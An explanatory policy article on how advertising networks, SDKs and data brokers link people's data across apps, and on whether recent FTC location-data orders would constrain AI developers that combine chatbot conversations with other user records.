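# Combining User Data Across Apps: What the Advertising Precedent Offers for AI Developers

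## What does it mean to combine a person's data across apps?

Combining a person's data across apps means joining the records that separate products hold about that person. Advertising networks, which place advertisements in other companies' apps and websites, have done this for over a decade with location histories, page visits and purchases. This has led to orders against particular companies, permission prompts on phones and consent rules. AI developers can now do something similar with more intimate material. A company that runs a chatbot can link what people tell the chatbot with their email, searches, purchases and social media activity. Whether rules made for advertising networks can also govern AI developers is unsettled, and depends largely on who holds the data, how the records are joined and what the company does with them.

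### First parties, third parties and brokers

Privacy rules for advertising often start by distinguishing the company a person means to deal with from everyone else. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, also known as CalPrivacy) defines a first party in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) as a consumer-facing business with which the person "intends and expects to interact". A third party is any other company that receives data from the product. When someone opens a weather app, the weather company is the first party. But the app may also contain a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from another company for a feature such as advertising or crash reporting. An SDK can send data back to the company that wrote it without the user seeing any sign of this. Websites can also send data to third parties. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025),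 a survey of research on web tracking, reports that 92% of web pages have at least one third-party tracker.

A data broker is a company that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. California's deletion system reaches over 600 active brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Under CPPA's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a business with its own customers still counts as a broker for any data it sells that it collected outside its dealings with them.

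Combining data means putting data from two or more products into one record or dataset. Cross-use means using data from one product to run another, with or without merging the records. For example, a chatbot might look up a person's recent searches before it answers, without storing anything new. "Linking" covers both combining and cross-use. A rule that banned only merged databases would still allow the chatbot's lookup.

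Linking also doesn't require a third party. An AI developer that runs an email service and a search engine, for example, could link a great deal of data from its own products. *Privacy Principles* (2025), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, treats a "context" as a setting that people understand as distinct from others, whoever owns it. On that view, a company that moves data between two of its own contexts can violate privacy just as it could by giving the data to another company. California's right to opt out of sale and sharing, by contrast, concerns data that goes to third parties.

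### How companies join records

To join two records, a company needs a reason to think they concern the same person. The reason is usually an identifier, a value that appears in both records.

On a phone, the obvious identifier for matching records is the advertising ID, a string that the operating system assigns to the device and that different apps can pass on. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) follows an imaginary user, Alice, whose new app sends her advertising ID to several trackers along with her location, email address and phone model. Any two trackers that hold the ID can match their records. The ID contains no name, but brokers link such IDs to names, street addresses and phone numbers as a business. On the web, each tracker traditionally gives a visitor its own ID and stores it in a cookie, a small file that the browser keeps. Trackers then swap IDs,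 which is called cookie syncing, so that one company knows, for example, that its visitor 81 is another company's visitor 5502.

An email address lasts longer than a phone or a cookie, and people type the same one into shops, apps and chatbots. Companies often hash the address before sharing it so that it isn't in readable form. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. *Normalization and Encoding* describes the procedure for UID2, an identifier system used in targeted advertising. The company first removes any spaces at either end of the address and changes capitals to lower case, so User@Example.com becomes user@example.com. It then applies a standard hash function called SHA-256, which turns this address into 64 characters that begin b4c9a289 and end 5514.

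Nobody can read the address from those characters, but anyone who has the address can produce them. OpenAI lets shops that advertise in ChatGPT report their orders with a hashed email address attached. The sample order in *Conversions API*, OpenAI's guide for those shops, contains the same 64 characters as the UID2 example. The two methods give different results for some addresses, because UID2 removes full stops from Gmail addresses and OpenAI's instructions don't call for this, but a company that has the plain address can compute both versions.

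A hash function like SHA-256 always gives the same result for the same email address and, in practice, never gives the same result for two different addresses. Joining records on the hash therefore finds the same pairs as joining on the address itself. A company could prevent this by adding its own secret to each address before hashing, but then its hashes wouldn't match any other company's, and the advertiser wants them to match. Neither recipe includes such a secret.

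Hashing does give some protection against a thief who steals the list and has no addresses to compare it with, but even that protection is weak for short identifiers. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, returned to the subject in 2024 because companies kept describing hashed data as anonymous. They cited a demonstration by Ed Felten, the agency's former chief technologist, that a computer can hash every possible Social Security number and find the one that matches, which now takes seconds. California's deletion system depends on hashes identifying people. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* explains that residents submit an email address, phone number or advertising ID, the system hashes it, and brokers hash their own records in the same way to find the people whose data they must delete.

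A common login makes all this unnecessary, because when one account opens a company's email, search and chatbot, the account number joins the records exactly. Some companies also share logins with each other. MDN's *Privacy primer*, a guide for web developers, gives this as a legitimate case of recognising a person across sites, because the person is asking for it. Logins help outside trackers as well. OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel* documentation tells shops to send a visitor's hashed details once they become available, for instance after login. Those details can then link a visit that began without a name to other records that contain them.

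Finally, a company can match patterns instead of using an identifier. W3C counts this as recognition even when the match is only probable. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites two well-known results: zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population, and four records of where and when a person was single out 95% of the people in mobile phone datasets. If two datasets both contain the same person's four records, a company can use them to join the datasets.

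Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same with ordinary writing. They took users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and had models extract personal details from the posts, search for similar profiles and reason about the best candidates. When tuned so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older statistical method. These users had never hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to find than most. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across film communities, the share of matches found fell to 2.8%. The researchers also tried transcripts of scientists talking to an AI interviewer about their work, and by the researchers' own manual check, a model correctly named 9 of 33. A chatbot developer can therefore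 strip the email address from a conversation and still leave enough in the text to link it to other data about the same person.

### Three records and one email address

An invented example shows what combining data across apps adds. Nora uses a weather app, an online shop and a chatbot, run by three unrelated companies. She has given all three the email address user@example.com and no other personal details except those below.

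| Company | Identifier | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weather app | b4c9a289…5514 | Phone on Alder Street every night; at a bus depot from 5 a.m. on weekdays; at a general hospital on March 10 and March 24 |
| Shop | b4c9a289…5514 | March 12: cutlery with thick, weighted handles, sent to a parcel locker |
| Chatbot | b4c9a289…5514 | March 2: a question about whether a hand that shakes at rest can be an early sign of Parkinson's disease |

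The weather company has the most revealing record. It can work out where Nora lives and probably where she works, and it can see that she went to a hospital twice, though she may have been visiting a friend or delivering a parcel. The shop knows somebody wanted heavy cutlery. The chatbot company has a health question about a shaking hand, but cannot tell whose hand it is or where the person who asked lives. Now suppose one company obtains all three records and joins them on the hash.

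| b4c9a289…5514 | Source |
|---|---|
| Lives on Alder Street, at a bus depot from 5 a.m. on weekdays | Weather app |
| March 2: asks about a shaking hand and Parkinson's disease | Chatbot |
| March 10: at a general hospital | Weather app |
| March 12: buys weighted cutlery, which can steady a shaking hand | Shop |
| March 24: at the same hospital | Weather app |

Several inferences are available only from the joined record:

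- The shaking hand is probably Nora's own.
- She has probably taken the symptom to a hospital, and the second visit suggests tests or treatment.
- Someone who may have a neurological disease starts work at a bus depot at five in the morning, and may well drive a bus.
- The chatbot account, which had no address attached, belongs to someone who sleeps on Alder Street.

Some of this could be wrong. If Nora's father lives with her and has the tremor, she might ask the question, take him to the hospital and buy him the cutlery, and the joined record would look the same. An employer or insurer who relied on that record would mistake Nora for the one with the tremor.

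The cutlery example also shows a problem with rules that protect listed kinds of data. CPPA classes precise location as sensitive, along with information that a business collects and analyses about someone's health. Cutlery is on no such list, but it becomes evidence about an illness when combined with two hospital visits and a question about Parkinson's disease.

### Purpose and permission

Nora gave the weather app her location to get a forecast. Purpose limitation is the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. In W3C's version, a company should specify the purpose when it asks for data and should not use the data for anything else. The stated purpose should be specific enough that someone familiar with the setting could pick a means of achieving it, a standard that "to improve our services" hardly meets.

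California's approach is based on people's reasonable expectations. One factor in the text in Prighter's *Restrictions on the Collection and Use of Personal Information* is the relationship between the person and the business. It gives the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location. A weather app is a harder case because its users do expect that. They can object only to the later use of their location, when it helps someone else interpret a question about a tremor.

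Purpose limitation restricts the company regardless of what its users click. Notice and consent rules depend more on the user. Under a notice rule, the company may go ahead once it has told people what data it collects and why, which it must do before or when it collects the data. Under opt-out, it may go ahead until the person refuses. Under opt-in, it must wait until the person agrees. Nora might read the same sentence about "partners" under all three rules, but if she does nothing, only opt-in prevents the company from combining her records.

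Most people do nothing most of the time, so the default largely determines what happens to their data. By July 2026, over 325,000 of California's roughly 39 million residents had used the state's deletion system, which sends one request to every registered data broker. The system was only half a year old, and some residents may never have heard of it, but any scheme that waits for people to act will miss those who don't know about it. People can also be subject to defaults they never see. The order reports that shops send to OpenAI include an opt-out setting for future personalisation, which is off unless the shop turns it on.

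### Four uses of linked data

A company that holds Nora's joined record can do at least four things with it, and permission for one does not obviously cover the others.

The company can use the combined data to answer Nora's questions. If she asks the chatbot which hospital appointments clash with her shifts, it needs her location history or her calendar to answer. W3C describes a use as ancillary when the direct benefit goes mainly to someone other than the person the data concerns. This use is not ancillary, because Nora gets the benefit directly. The company can also recommend content she did not ask for, such as exercise videos for people with Parkinson's disease. She might welcome the videos or find them alarming, particularly if she has told nobody about her tremor. To choose them, the company has to predict her health or interests, which California's regulations define as profiling.

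Targeted advertising uses the same predictions on behalf of paying advertisers. Sometimes it only has to match users' contact details against an advertiser's list, with no prediction involved. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reported that in May 2026 OpenAI began letting advertisers upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers, hashed or plain, to limit a campaign to the ChatGPT users on a list or to exclude them. A shop with Nora's address on its customer list could reach her that way without learning anything about her conversations.

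Training differs from the other uses. The developer gives a model the data as examples to learn from, and that model then serves everyone. Nobody has to look up Nora's record again, and she may notice no change in what the chatbot tells her. If she later has the record deleted, the model stays the same unless the developer retrains or alters it.

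## How did advertising networks and data brokers build profiles across apps?

Advertising networks received data from several of a person's phone apps by writing software development kits (SDKs) that thousands of unrelated developers built into their apps. Each developer dealt with the network separately and added the SDK to get advertising revenue or a ready-made feature. The network ended up with the same code running in one person's weather app, games and shopping apps. Data brokers got their records from their own SDKs, other companies' SDKs and the auctions that sell advertising space.

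Nearly all the measurements below come from Android, whose apps researchers can download in bulk and take apart. Most are five to fourteen years old, so they are a better guide to how the profiles came about than to phones today.

### How an SDK gets an app's permissions

Android runs each app in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps it away from other apps' files. An app that wants something sensitive, such as the phone's location or contact list, needs the user's permission. An SDK gets the same access in four steps:

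1. A developer adds the SDK to an app and publishes the two as one program.
2. The developer lists the permissions that the program may ask for. Some are there only because the SDK wants them.
3. The user grants a permission, such as location, to the app.
4. Android gives the running program a single identity. When the SDK asks for the location, Android treats this as a request from the app and allows it.

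Google's *SDK Runtime overview* states that SDKs inherit the privileges of their host app, including access to its memory and storage. Web browsers are stricter. If someone lets a web page use their location, another company's advertisement on that page can't read it unless the page passes it on.

Some advertising networks used this access more freely than others. *Investigating User Privacy in Android Ad Libraries* (Stevens, Gibler and colleagues, 2012) compared the documentation of 13 advertising SDKs with their code, and checked what the SDKs sent against real traffic from a large US network operator. Airpush's SDK added the phone's coordinates to its ad requests whenever the app had permission to read them, whereas Google's AdMob left the developer to supply them. Mobclix's SDK could use seven permissions that its documentation didn't mention, including access to contacts and the calendar,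 although it asked the user before accessing either.

### The same SDK in several apps

Suppose Nora lets her weather app use her location and a messaging app read her contacts, but gives neither app both permissions. Both apps contain the same advertising SDK, which can read her location in the weather app and her contacts in the messaging app. If both copies of the SDK send this data to the advertising network's server with an identifier for the phone, the server can put her location and contacts in one record.

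In *Intra-Library Collusion*, Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017) named the practice after "library", another word for an SDK. The SDK's copies don't have to communicate on the phone, since the network can combine their data on its server. Let L be the set of permissions that the SDK's code can use, and let P₁ to Pₙ be the sets of permissions that the n apps hold. Inside app i, the SDK can use L ∩ Pᵢ, the permissions in both sets. Across all the apps, it can use L ∩ (P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ). Taylor and colleagues measured the gain as the size of this pooled set minus the largest number of permissions the SDK could use in any single app. For Nora's phone, that is 2 − 1, or one extra permission.

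Pooling also requires the SDK to recognise the same phone in different apps. This was easy in 2012, when Stevens and colleagues found that each network's SDK sent the same device identifier from every app that contained it. Some networks hashed the identifier first, but hashed identifiers could still be matched, just as hashed email addresses can.

Outsiders cannot see an advertising network's servers join records, so Taylor and colleagues measured how many phones gave an SDK the opportunity to combine data from different apps. In 14,976 apps with over a million downloads each, they identified the SDK code and the permissions it could use. They then matched the results to lists of the apps on 30,444 phones whose owners had volunteered for the Device Analyzer research project.

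On 57.6% of the phones, at least one SDK could have gained permissions by pooling them across apps, and on about a fifth, three or more SDKs could have done so. In 69.2% of cases, the SDK would have gained only one extra permission. Facebook's SDK accounted for 31.3% of the opportunities and the advertising SDK MoPub for 21.8%.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 11,774 of the apps, comparing the versions available in October 2014 with those from about two and a half years later, and found that the opportunities had also grown.

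| SDKs per phone that could gain by pooling | Phones, with 2014 app versions | Phones, with later versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| One | 24.7% | 21.3% |
| Two | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Three or more | 9.0% | 19.1% |

Both columns use the same lists of installed apps, so the change comes entirely from developers adding SDKs and from apps and SDKs using more permissions.

These figures could be off in either direction. The researchers assumed that users had granted every permission an app listed, which overstates the opportunity on phones where people had refused some, but they also left out less popular apps, which understates it. The larger uncertainty is whether any network used the opportunity at all, which can't be determined from the study. Taylor and colleagues estimated that advertising SDKs sent sensitive data from the average phone 2.4 times a day, but they calculated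 this from records of which apps people opened and assumed that each SDK sent data once per app per day.

### What SDKs could do and what researchers saw

Researchers study SDKs mainly through static analysis, which means reading a program's code to find what it could do, and dynamic analysis, which means running the program and recording what it does. Static analysis picks up things the program may never do, and dynamic analysis misses anything the test didn't trigger, so the two can give very different numbers for the same practice. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) found that SDKs from two companies shared a phone's permanent identifier between apps, so that apps without permission to read it got it through apps that had permission. Of 88,113 apps, only 159 contained the code, and the researchers saw only 13 use it.

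An app's developer can also give an SDK facts that no permission covers. In *A Case of Collusion*, Book and Wallach (2013) collected 114,000 free apps and identified 103 advertising and analytics SDKs in them. They listed every call that the apms made to these SDKs to work out what each SDK could accept. Eleven of the 20 most common SDKs had calls for passing on personal data, such as age, gender or household income.

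Few app developers wrote code to pass users' personal details to advertising networks. About 2% of apps had code to pass on gender, 1.6% location and 1.5% age, while almost none had code to pass on a name or email address. However, such code was most common in the least and the most popular apps, with a peak among those with 5 to 10 million installations, so a typical user was more likely to have one of these apps than the percentages suggest. The figures come from static analysis, which shows that developers had written the calls but not how often the calls sent data.

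In 2016, Demetriou, Merrill and colleagues studied what an advertising SDK could learn about a user if it used everything Android allowed (*Free for All! Assessing User Data Exposure to Advertising Libraries on Android*). They identified four sources of data: the app's permissions, the files it stores, what the user types into it, and the list of other apps on the phone. To test what an SDK could learn from stored files, they put their own code where an advertising SDK would run. In a pregnancy app, the code could read the user's symptoms and dates of intercourse, and in an app for people with depression, it could read the password. They didn't find advertising networks reading these files.

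Advertising networks were already collecting the list of other apps on a user's phone. Of 2,535 apps, 318 contained advertising SDKs with code to request the list, which at the time needed no permission. An earlier study had found such code in only 3 of 50 advertising SDKs, and by 2016 Demetriou and colleagues counted 28 SDKs with it. A pregnancy app, a dating app or a diabetes diary on the list can reveal something about the phone's owner. Using survey answers and app lists from 243 people, the researchers were able to train software to infer traits such as age and marital status.

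Some SDKs took data from other companies' SDKs. Two SDKs in the same app aren't isolated from each other, so either can call the other's functions. In *Understanding Malicious Cross-library Data Harvesting on Android* (2021), Wang, Xiao and colleagues searched 1.3 million apps for SDKs that took data this way in violation of the other company's terms of service. They found 42, which took data from 16 other SDKs and appeared in more than 19,000 apps with 9 billion total downloads.

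Those totals include practices that vary widely in seriousness. The most widespread of the 42, from the Russian company Yandex, was in about 8,000 of the apps. It breached Google's terms by collecting Google's advertising ID together with another device identifier without disclosure. OneAudience's SDK was in 1,738 apps and took people's names, email addresses and other details from their Facebook accounts. Most of the evidence comes from static analysis, but the researchers also ran seven of the SDKs, including OneAudience's, in real apps and confirmed that all seven sent Facebook data to their own servers.

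Developers earned 1.5 to 3 cents per installation for including OneAudience's SDK or a similar one in their apps. OneAudience belonged to a digital marketing company and shared data about mobile users with Nielsen, a market research firm whose customers could use the data for marketing, including political marketing. After the researchers reported the practice, Facebook and Twitter took legal action and OneAudience stopped.

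### What newer measurements show

*Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on 52 SDKs that can scan for nearby Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth beacons, the small transmitters that shops use to detect phones indoors. Such scans reveal where a phone is even without satellite positioning, because databases list the locations of millions of routers. The researchers found the SDKs in 9,976 apps. They ran nearly all of these apps on test phones in the EU for eight to ten minutes each, fed them fake signals and recorded the data the apps sent.

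Eighty-six percent of the apps collected at least one sensitive kind of data, though the advertising ID alone was enough for an app to count. About a fifth sent the phone's location, and under 2% sent the name of the router it was connected to. All the apps had scanning SDKs, so the percentages don't apply to apps in general. They may be too low even for these apps, since a ten-minute test misses a lot and phones outside the EU may get less protection.

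The most important finding for joining records is that SDKs collect identifiers that could let a network recognize a phone after its advertising ID is reset. Android lets people reset this ID, which should separate their future records from their past ones. But if a network receives advertising ID A with permanent device number 7 in March, and advertising ID B with the same device number in April, it can tell that A and B belong to the same phone and link the records despite the reset. Girish and colleagues call this ID bridging. They saw 61 SDKs collect identifiers in combinations that would allow it, including 45 that were not among the 52 they had set out to study. Google's rules forbid linking the advertising ID to a permanent identifier for advertising or analytics unless the app tells its users. As with pooled permissions, the tests show what data reached the companies' servers, but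 it is an inference that the companies then joined the records.

By reading the code, Girish and colleagues also found 24 scanning SDKs that shared scan results or locations with other companies' advertising and tracking SDKs in the same app. Android still puts no barrier between them. Google had designed one, *SDK Runtime*, which would have run SDKs in a separate compartment with fewer permissions. In October 2025 the company announced that it was retiring most of its Privacy Sandbox advertising technologies because too few companies had adopted them, and PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* (2025) lists SDK Runtime among those being retired. SDK Runtime would have limited what each copy of an SDK could read on the phone, but a network could still have combined whatever the copies sent to its server.

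### From a phone to a buyer

A location record can consist of just an advertising ID, a pair of coordinates and a time. Nora's phone produces one when she arrives at the bus depot and checks the forecast. The record can then reach a broker in two ways.

The first is through an SDK in the weather app. The SDK may belong to the broker, or to an analytics or advertising company that resells the data. The app's SDK may also get the location from another SDK. For example, Girish and colleagues found that code from X-Mode, a company that aggregated and sold location data, used a widely available beacon SDK to scan for Bluetooth signals.

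The second is an advertising auction. When the weather app has space for an advertisement, its SDK can offer the space through an exchange, a marketplace that auctions it in a fraction of a second. The exchange sends many potential buyers a description of the space and the phone, often with the advertising ID and location, so that they can decide what to bid. Only the winner shows an advertisement, but every bidder receives the data, and a broker can join auctions mainly to collect it. The weather company chose whose SDK to include in its app, but it may have no idea who received Nora's location through the auction.

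The broker then groups the records from all its sources by advertising ID. The weather app may supply one record from five in the morning, a game another from Nora's bus ride, and a shopping app a third from the evening. Arranged by time, the records trace Nora's day, though no single app had to collect all of it.

Girish and colleagues report that buyers include marketing firms, banks and insurers. They also cite press reports that the FBI and US immigration authorities obtained location data that came from SDKs in ordinary apps. Other reports describe brokers selling records of visits to abortion clinics, and data on sale in Germany exposed the movements of military personnel. The FTC has since acted against several companies in this trade, including X-Mode.

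### How a few locations single out a person

Even a trail with no name attached offers little anonymity, because hardly anyone else goes to the same places at the same times.

The earlier finding that four records single out 95% of people comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), which studied fifteen months of a mobile operator's records covering 1.5 million people. Each record gave a phone's location to the nearest antenna and the time to the nearest hour. The researchers picked a few of a person's records at random and counted how many people in the dataset had been in all the same places at the same hours. Making the places and times less precise lowered the 95% figure only slowly.

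In 2021, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye) addressed the objection that people might be harder to single out in a larger crowd. It estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. App data can also be much more precise than antenna records, since satellite positioning can place a phone at a particular building.

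After singling out a trail, someone who wants to name its owner also needs to know a few places that person has been from another source, or have another identifier to match. Home and work are often enough. A colleague who knows that Nora lives on Alder Street and starts at the depot at five could probably pick out her trail without her advertising ID, and would then find both of her visits to the hospital.

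## What did United States regulators forbid, and what did they leave alone?

The FTC has tried to stop companies from selling records like those of Nora's two hospital visits. Between 2024 and 2026, it settled with five companies that collected or traded phone locations, and all five now operate under orders that restrict selling. The orders differ on whether a company may use the same records itself, and the newest, against the broker Kochava, has no general ban on use. A developer that links data from its own products and sells none of it could comply with a ban on selling without changing anything.

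### Deception and unfairness

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their choices, whether through a false statement or an omission. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

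The FTC accused X-Mode, the location broker whose successor is Outlogic, of both deception and unfairness. According to the law firm Covington, the deception claim was that the company hadn't told people it supplied their locations to government contractors for national security purposes. The unfairness claims covered selling data about visits to medical and religious sites, ignoring people's choices about tracking, and failing to check that apps had obtained informed consent.

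InMarket, a digital marketing company, also faced both kinds of claim. It collected people's locations through its own apps and through its SDK in other companies' apps, then combined them with other data to target advertising. According to the FTC, InMarket didn't fully inform people that it would combine their data or use it for advertising in this way. This is the closest of the five cases to an AI developer's situation, because InMarket had its own users and the FTC objected to how it used their data in its own advertising business.

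A company can often answer a deception claim by rewriting its notices. An unfairness claim is harder to answer, and the complaint against the data broker Mobilewalla alleged only unfairness. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists five counts: selling sensitive locations, targeting people by sensitive characteristics, collecting data from advertising auctions it hadn't won, using locations without verifying consent, and keeping them indefinitely. Mobilewalla had built audience segments, or lists of people to target, for pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. To check consent, it typically read the disclosures of three to five of a supplier's apps, though some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps.

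Kochava fought the unfairness theory in court. The FTC sued in August 2022. In May 2023, Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint because it hadn't alleged a "significant risk" of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* (2026). In February 2024, he let the FTC's amended complaint proceed. He accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury, and that examples of harm from the sale of similar data could support the claim even if none involved Kochava's data. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether Kochava had broken the law.

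Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, but for AI developers the orders are evidence of what the FTC considers unlawful and what it is likely to demand.

### The five orders

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against X-Mode forbids the company to sell, share "or otherwise use in any products or services" location data associated with sensitive places. The order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel has the same wording, and the order against Mobilewalla has nearly the same. The Kochava order omits the words about use.

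| | X-Mode/Outlogic (2024) | InMarket (2024) | Gravy Analytics (2025) | Mobilewalla (2025) | Kochava (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main conduct alleged | Sold visits to sensitive places; disregarded tracking choices | Used and combined locations for advertising without properly informing people | Sold lists of visitors to health facilities and places of worship | Kept auction data; sold sensitive audience segments | Sold locations from hundreds of millions of devices |
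| Data under the main ban | Visits to sensitive places | All precise location data | Visits to sensitive places | Visits to sensitive places | Visits to sensitive places, from a shorter list |
| Ban on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on own use | Yes, with two exceptions | Consent required in its own apps; limits on targeting by sensitive place | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, with one exception | No |
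| Consent to confirm with suppliers | Express if feasible, otherwise specific | Informed consent | Express if feasible, otherwise specific | Express if feasible, otherwise specific | Express if available, otherwise specific |
| Supplier checks | At the start, then yearly | Yes, for apps with its SDK | At the start, then yearly | At the start, then yearly | At the start, then yearly |
| Old data collected without consent | Delete, de-identify or make non-sensitive | Delete or de-identify | Delete or de-identify | Delete, de-identify or make non-sensitive | De-identify or make non-sensitive |
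| Products built from that data | Delete | Delete, unless people consent or the data is de-identified | Delete | Delete, with exceptions similar to those for the data | No requirement |

One exception in the X-Mode and Gravy Analytics orders lets each company convert sensitive location data into data that is no longer sensitive or no longer location data. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to remove the exception from the X-Mode order because a broker could infer something from a visit, discard the coordinates, and face no further limits on the inference. If X-Mode held Nora's trail, for example, it could turn two hospital visits into the label "probable patient". EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations made the same objection and also argued that all location data is sensitive.

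The Mobilewalla order closes this route by defining converting as de-identifying. Attaching other information to the data doesn't count as converting it, and data linked to an advertising ID or a home address doesn't count as de-identified. The order also bars Mobilewalla from keeping personal data from advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them, and from selling locations that could reveal where someone lives. Kochava's order contains neither of these last two restrictions.

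### What Kochava must do

The FTC announced the Kochava settlement in May 2026, and Judge Winmill entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) on June 25, giving it the force of law. The order lasts ten years, compared with 20 for the X-Mode and Mobilewalla orders. It covers Kochava and Collective Data Solutions (CDS), the subsidiary that took over Kochava's broker business. Many of the duties apply to CDS now and would apply to Kochava only if Kochava went back to selling or using location data.

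The sales ban depends on a list of places that CDS had to draw up within 90 days, by September 23, and must review every three months. The list must include medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare, shelters and services for homeless people or survivors of domestic violence, and military or federal law enforcement sites. X-Mode's list also had to include prisons, union offices, organisations serving particular ethnic groups, and services for refugees and immigrants. Nora's hospital belongs on both lists, but her home and the bus depot don't, so CDS may sell a trail between those two places if it has confirmed consent.

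CDS must assess each supplier to confirm consent within 30 days of a new agreement or of first receiving data, and then every year. It must confirm either "affirmative express consent", if that is available, or that people "specifically consent" to the collection, use and disclosure of their locations. Under the order, affirmative express consent requires people to agree freely and unambiguously after seeing a clear notice of what the company collects and why. The notice must be separate from any privacy policy or terms of service, and must include links explaining who receives the data and how to withdraw consent. The consent is invalid if the interface impairs people's choice. The order does not define "specifically consent", which leaves room for a weaker standard.

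If CDS can't confirm consent, it must stop using or selling the supplier's data. If that data concerns a sensitive place, CDS must start deleting it or making it non-sensitive within two days, and normally finish within another 30. People can withdraw consent or request deletion, and CDS has 30 days to comply. They can also ask who received their location data, unless CDS offers to pass deletion requests on to those recipients.

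The ban doesn't apply to every buyer, because the order's definition of precise location data excludes data used for security purposes, by federal bodies for national security, or by law enforcement to respond to an imminent threat to someone's life. The supplier checks still apply to such data because they use a separate definition without these exclusions.

CDS and Kochava don't have to file their first full compliance report with the FTC until June 2027, so it's too early to know how the order works in practice.

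### Would an AI assistant fit the exception?

The ban on Kochava's data sales exempts data that the company uses to provide a service the person directly requested, if it has a direct relationship with that person and their affirmative express consent. A broker can rarely meet these conditions because it seldom deals with the people in its records, but an AI developer with millions of account holders often could.

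Suppose Nora's chatbot company also holds her location history. Whether the exception would cover its use of her hospital visits depends on how the personalisation came about:

- **She asks whether her next hospital appointment clashes with a shift.** This is a direct request. If she has given express consent, the assistant could send the hospital's location to an outside calendar service to answer her.
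- **She turns on a setting that personalises answers using her location history.** She has requested personalisation in general, but may not expect her hospital visits to affect an answer about travel insurance. The order doesn't define "directly requested". The word "directly" favours a narrow reading, under which she would have to ask for the particular help, but a company could argue that turning on the setting was enough.
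- **The company turns the setting on for everyone and mentions it in the privacy policy.** This fails, because Nora has requested nothing and the notice isn't separate from the policy.
- **The company uses her visits to choose advertisements or train a model.** This also fails unless she asked for it, even if she agreed to it in a separate notice. Consent and a request are separate conditions.

This test is demanding, but under the Kochava order a company has to meet it only to disclose the data. A developer that keeps the record of Nora's visits on its own servers would need no exception. The X-Mode order has the same exception but also bans use, so the developer would have to meet the test for its own personalisation too. Mobilewalla's order has no such exception, presumably because the company collected nothing directly from consumers and so wasn't providing a service they had requested.

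### The gap between disclosure and use

The differences are easiest to see if one company runs Nora's weather app, shop and chatbot, and she has agreed to the collection of her location. Applied to that company, the main ban in each order would have these results:

| What the company does with her hospital visits | X-Mode wording | Mobilewalla wording | Kochava wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells them to an insurer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
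| Uses them to answer her question about appointments | Allowed with express consent | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Infers an illness and uses it to choose advertisements in its chatbot | Arguably allowed, by converting the data | Forbidden | Allowed |

None of these bans would stop the company from linking Nora's question about Parkinson's disease to her purchase of weighted cutlery, since neither is location data.

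In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, three former federal officials, two of whom had worked at the FTC, criticised the omission. They argue that a broker can misuse data without selling it, by classifying people from their movements and using the classifications to decide which offers, prices or advertisements each person sees. They also object to the shorter list of places and to the weaker limits on retention, which require a timetable for deletion but don't tie it to the purpose of collection.

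The criticism is right about the main ban but overstates the gap for a broker. CDS may not use supplier data without confirmed consent, and it must de-identify old data collected without express consent or make it non-sensitive, unless it can obtain records of consent. CDS may therefore analyse for its own purposes only the sensitive data that people agreed to share, perhaps on a vague notice. The gap is wider for a developer with its own apps, because the consent check in the Kochava order applies to suppliers, and a company that collects data itself has no supplier to assess.

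The FTC doesn't appear to have answered the criticism publicly. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier statement by Andrew Ferguson, who was a commissioner when the Federal Register printed it in December 2024 and chairman by the time of the Kochava settlement. Ferguson argued that any list of sensitive traits would be arbitrary or political, noting that the FTC's complaints mentioned political protests but not gun ownership. He preferred to require adequate consent to collect, use or sell data, and to treat conclusions drawn from the data the same way. He also doubted that Section 5 sets any standard for how long companies may keep data, and thought that only Congress could make a comprehensive privacy law.

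Ferguson also wanted consent for use, so his position explains the shorter list and looser retention terms better than it explains the missing ban on use. If applied consistently, his rule would in one respect protect Nora more than the X-Mode order does, because the label "probable patient" would need the same consent as the data on hospital visits used to infer it. But the rule would allow any internal linking she had agreed to, so her protection would depend heavily on the quality of the notice.

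The FTC could still act against internal linking even though the Kochava order does not include a ban on use. Its complaint alleged that Kochava both used and disclosed data unfairly, and the InMarket case concerned a company's own advertising. A developer that linked people's data without telling them could face a similar claim. But the FTC would have to bring a case and show deception or substantial injury, whereas under a ban on use the linking itself would be a violation.

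### Deleting what a company built from the data

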